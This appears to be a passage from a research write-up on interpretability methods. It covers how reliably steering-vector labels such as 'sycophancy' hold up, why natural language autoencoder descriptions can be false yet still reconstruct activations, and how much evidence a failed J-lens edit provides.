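Random directions averaged 26.5% of the vector's effect, so roughly a quarter of it could come from disturbing the model in any direction. The rest depends on direction, since reversing the vector reversed the effect. But directions with a cosine of 0.30 to the vector, about 73 degrees away from it, still achieved 73% of its effect. Many different vectors would therefore have passed a test for reducing sycophancy, including some that a researcher might have labelled differently. These figures come from one behaviour at one layer of one model, and the effect of other vectors may fall off faster as the direction changes.

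The researchers also used the original recipe to build 320 vectors after randomly switching which text in each pair counted as the sycophantic one. Four of these had a larger effect than the real vector, so the real vector narrowly missed the strict threshold the researchers had set in advance. But all four had a cosine similarity of at least 0.80 with the real vector. Switching labels at random sometimes leaves most of the original contrast in place, so this comparison partly tested the vector against near-copies of itself.

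A simpler check exposed a more serious problem with the label. The researchers took 64 facts and wrote two prompts for each, one where the user was wrong and one where the user was right. They tested two models and scored the answers in two ways, which gave four cases. In all four, the vector helped the model resist a mistaken user, the result a sycophancy paper would normally report. In three of them, it also made the model less likely to agree with a user who was *right*. The vector's effect is therefore better described as disagreeing with the user than as telling the truth.

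In human ratings of free-text answers, steering made DeepSeek-V2-Lite state the correct fact to mistaken users 17 percentage points more often, with no sign of harm when the user was right. On Qwen, the gain was under two points. DeepSeek had shown the contrary pattern on both automatic scores, so even the better label depends on how one measures the behaviour.

### Descriptions that are false but still useful

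Natural language autoencoders describe an activation in full sentences, but these descriptions can be false, so they may not avoid the labelling problem. Training rewards a description for helping to rebuild the activation, whether or not it is true. For example, the descriptions for the "grab it" couplet referred to an earlier line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", which was not in the prompt.

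Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a Claude model compare such statements with the original text. Statements about the general theme were right more often than names or quotations, and statements that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Deleting a true statement also tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but not consistently enough to check individual statements. These results cover only claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it, and nobody can check claims about what the model was planning or suspecting in the same way.

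Later experiments on Qwen2.5-7B showed that descriptions can be very inaccurate and still allow activations to be reconstructed. Training normally starts from descriptions written by Claude. The experimenters asked Claude to make every statement in them false, then trained as usual. The resulting autoencoder explained 68% of the variance in activations, compared with 70% for one that started from honest descriptions, though 99.3% of its statements were still implausible after training. Even for the autoencoder that started from honest descriptions, the share of plausible statements fell from 21% to 7.6% during training.

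Part of this may be because Claude's false descriptions still usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the paragraph about the end of the text reached 67%. The false statements could also vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor learned to decode. Training did remove material that was merely useless. In another version, every starting description ended by declaring that Carthage must be destroyed, and that sentence had disappeared about an eighth of the way through training. But training puts no such pressure on errors that improve the reconstruction or leave it no worse. These were small autoencoders for a fairly old model, and Anthropic's versions for Claude are more accurate.

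A successful edit to a description is weaker evidence than it appears that the original description was accurate. Changing "reward" to "penalty" made Claude Opus 4.6 give more odd numbers, and a random vector had less effect. This shows that the difference between the two reconstructions affects the model's choice. But the reconstructor is itself a language model that has learned the meanings of "reward" and "penalty", so it might produce a useful penalty vector from any sentence about rewards. To show that the original description was accurate, researchers could make the same change in descriptions of unrelated activations, or in sentences they wrote themselves, and check that the resulting vectors work less well.

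### What does a failed edit show?

A failed edit is evidence against the hypothesis only to the extent that the edit would have worked if the hypothesis were true. J-lens swaps on two-step questions succeed about 70% of the time on the larger Claude models. If such a swap would fail 98% of the time when the model isn't using the concept, a failure divides the odds that the model uses it by about three. If a method works only 10% of the time even on concepts the model does use, a failure lowers those odds by only 8%.

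Repeating the test adds limited evidence because the failures often share a cause. For example, the 48 trials with number words reused the same four concepts. If the J-lens has poor directions for those words, swaps between them would tend to fail together, and each failure after the first would add almost no evidence. Likewise, an edit that is too weak or made at the wrong layer will keep failing across prompts, whatever the model is using.

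The edit may also do what it was supposed to do without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues note that a model may represent a feature in more than one place, or have backup components that become active only when something overwrites the feature. A model can also use its own output as a backup. Deleting the strongest J-space directions hurt Claude's performance on school maths problems much less when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly.

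A failed edit is most informative when the same edit succeeds elsewhere. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the author that Claude named but not the language in which it continued the passage. The success shows that the direction, layers and strength were adequate for at least one use of the concept, so the failure is probably due to the task. The number-word swaps had no comparable success in the same test, so they may have failed because the model calculates with something else or because the directions were poor.

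When no such success is available, researchers can create one. *SteerCheck* recommends adding directions whose overlap with an effective direction is known, and finding the smallest overlap the test can detect. A test that misses even a large overlap can't support the claim that a vector has no specific effect. *SteerCheck* ran this check for the average effect but not for its stricter test, which uses the prompts where steering helped least or did harm. The sycophancy vector failed the stricter test, and *SteerCheck* counts this as a failure to establish a specific effect, not as evidence that there is none.
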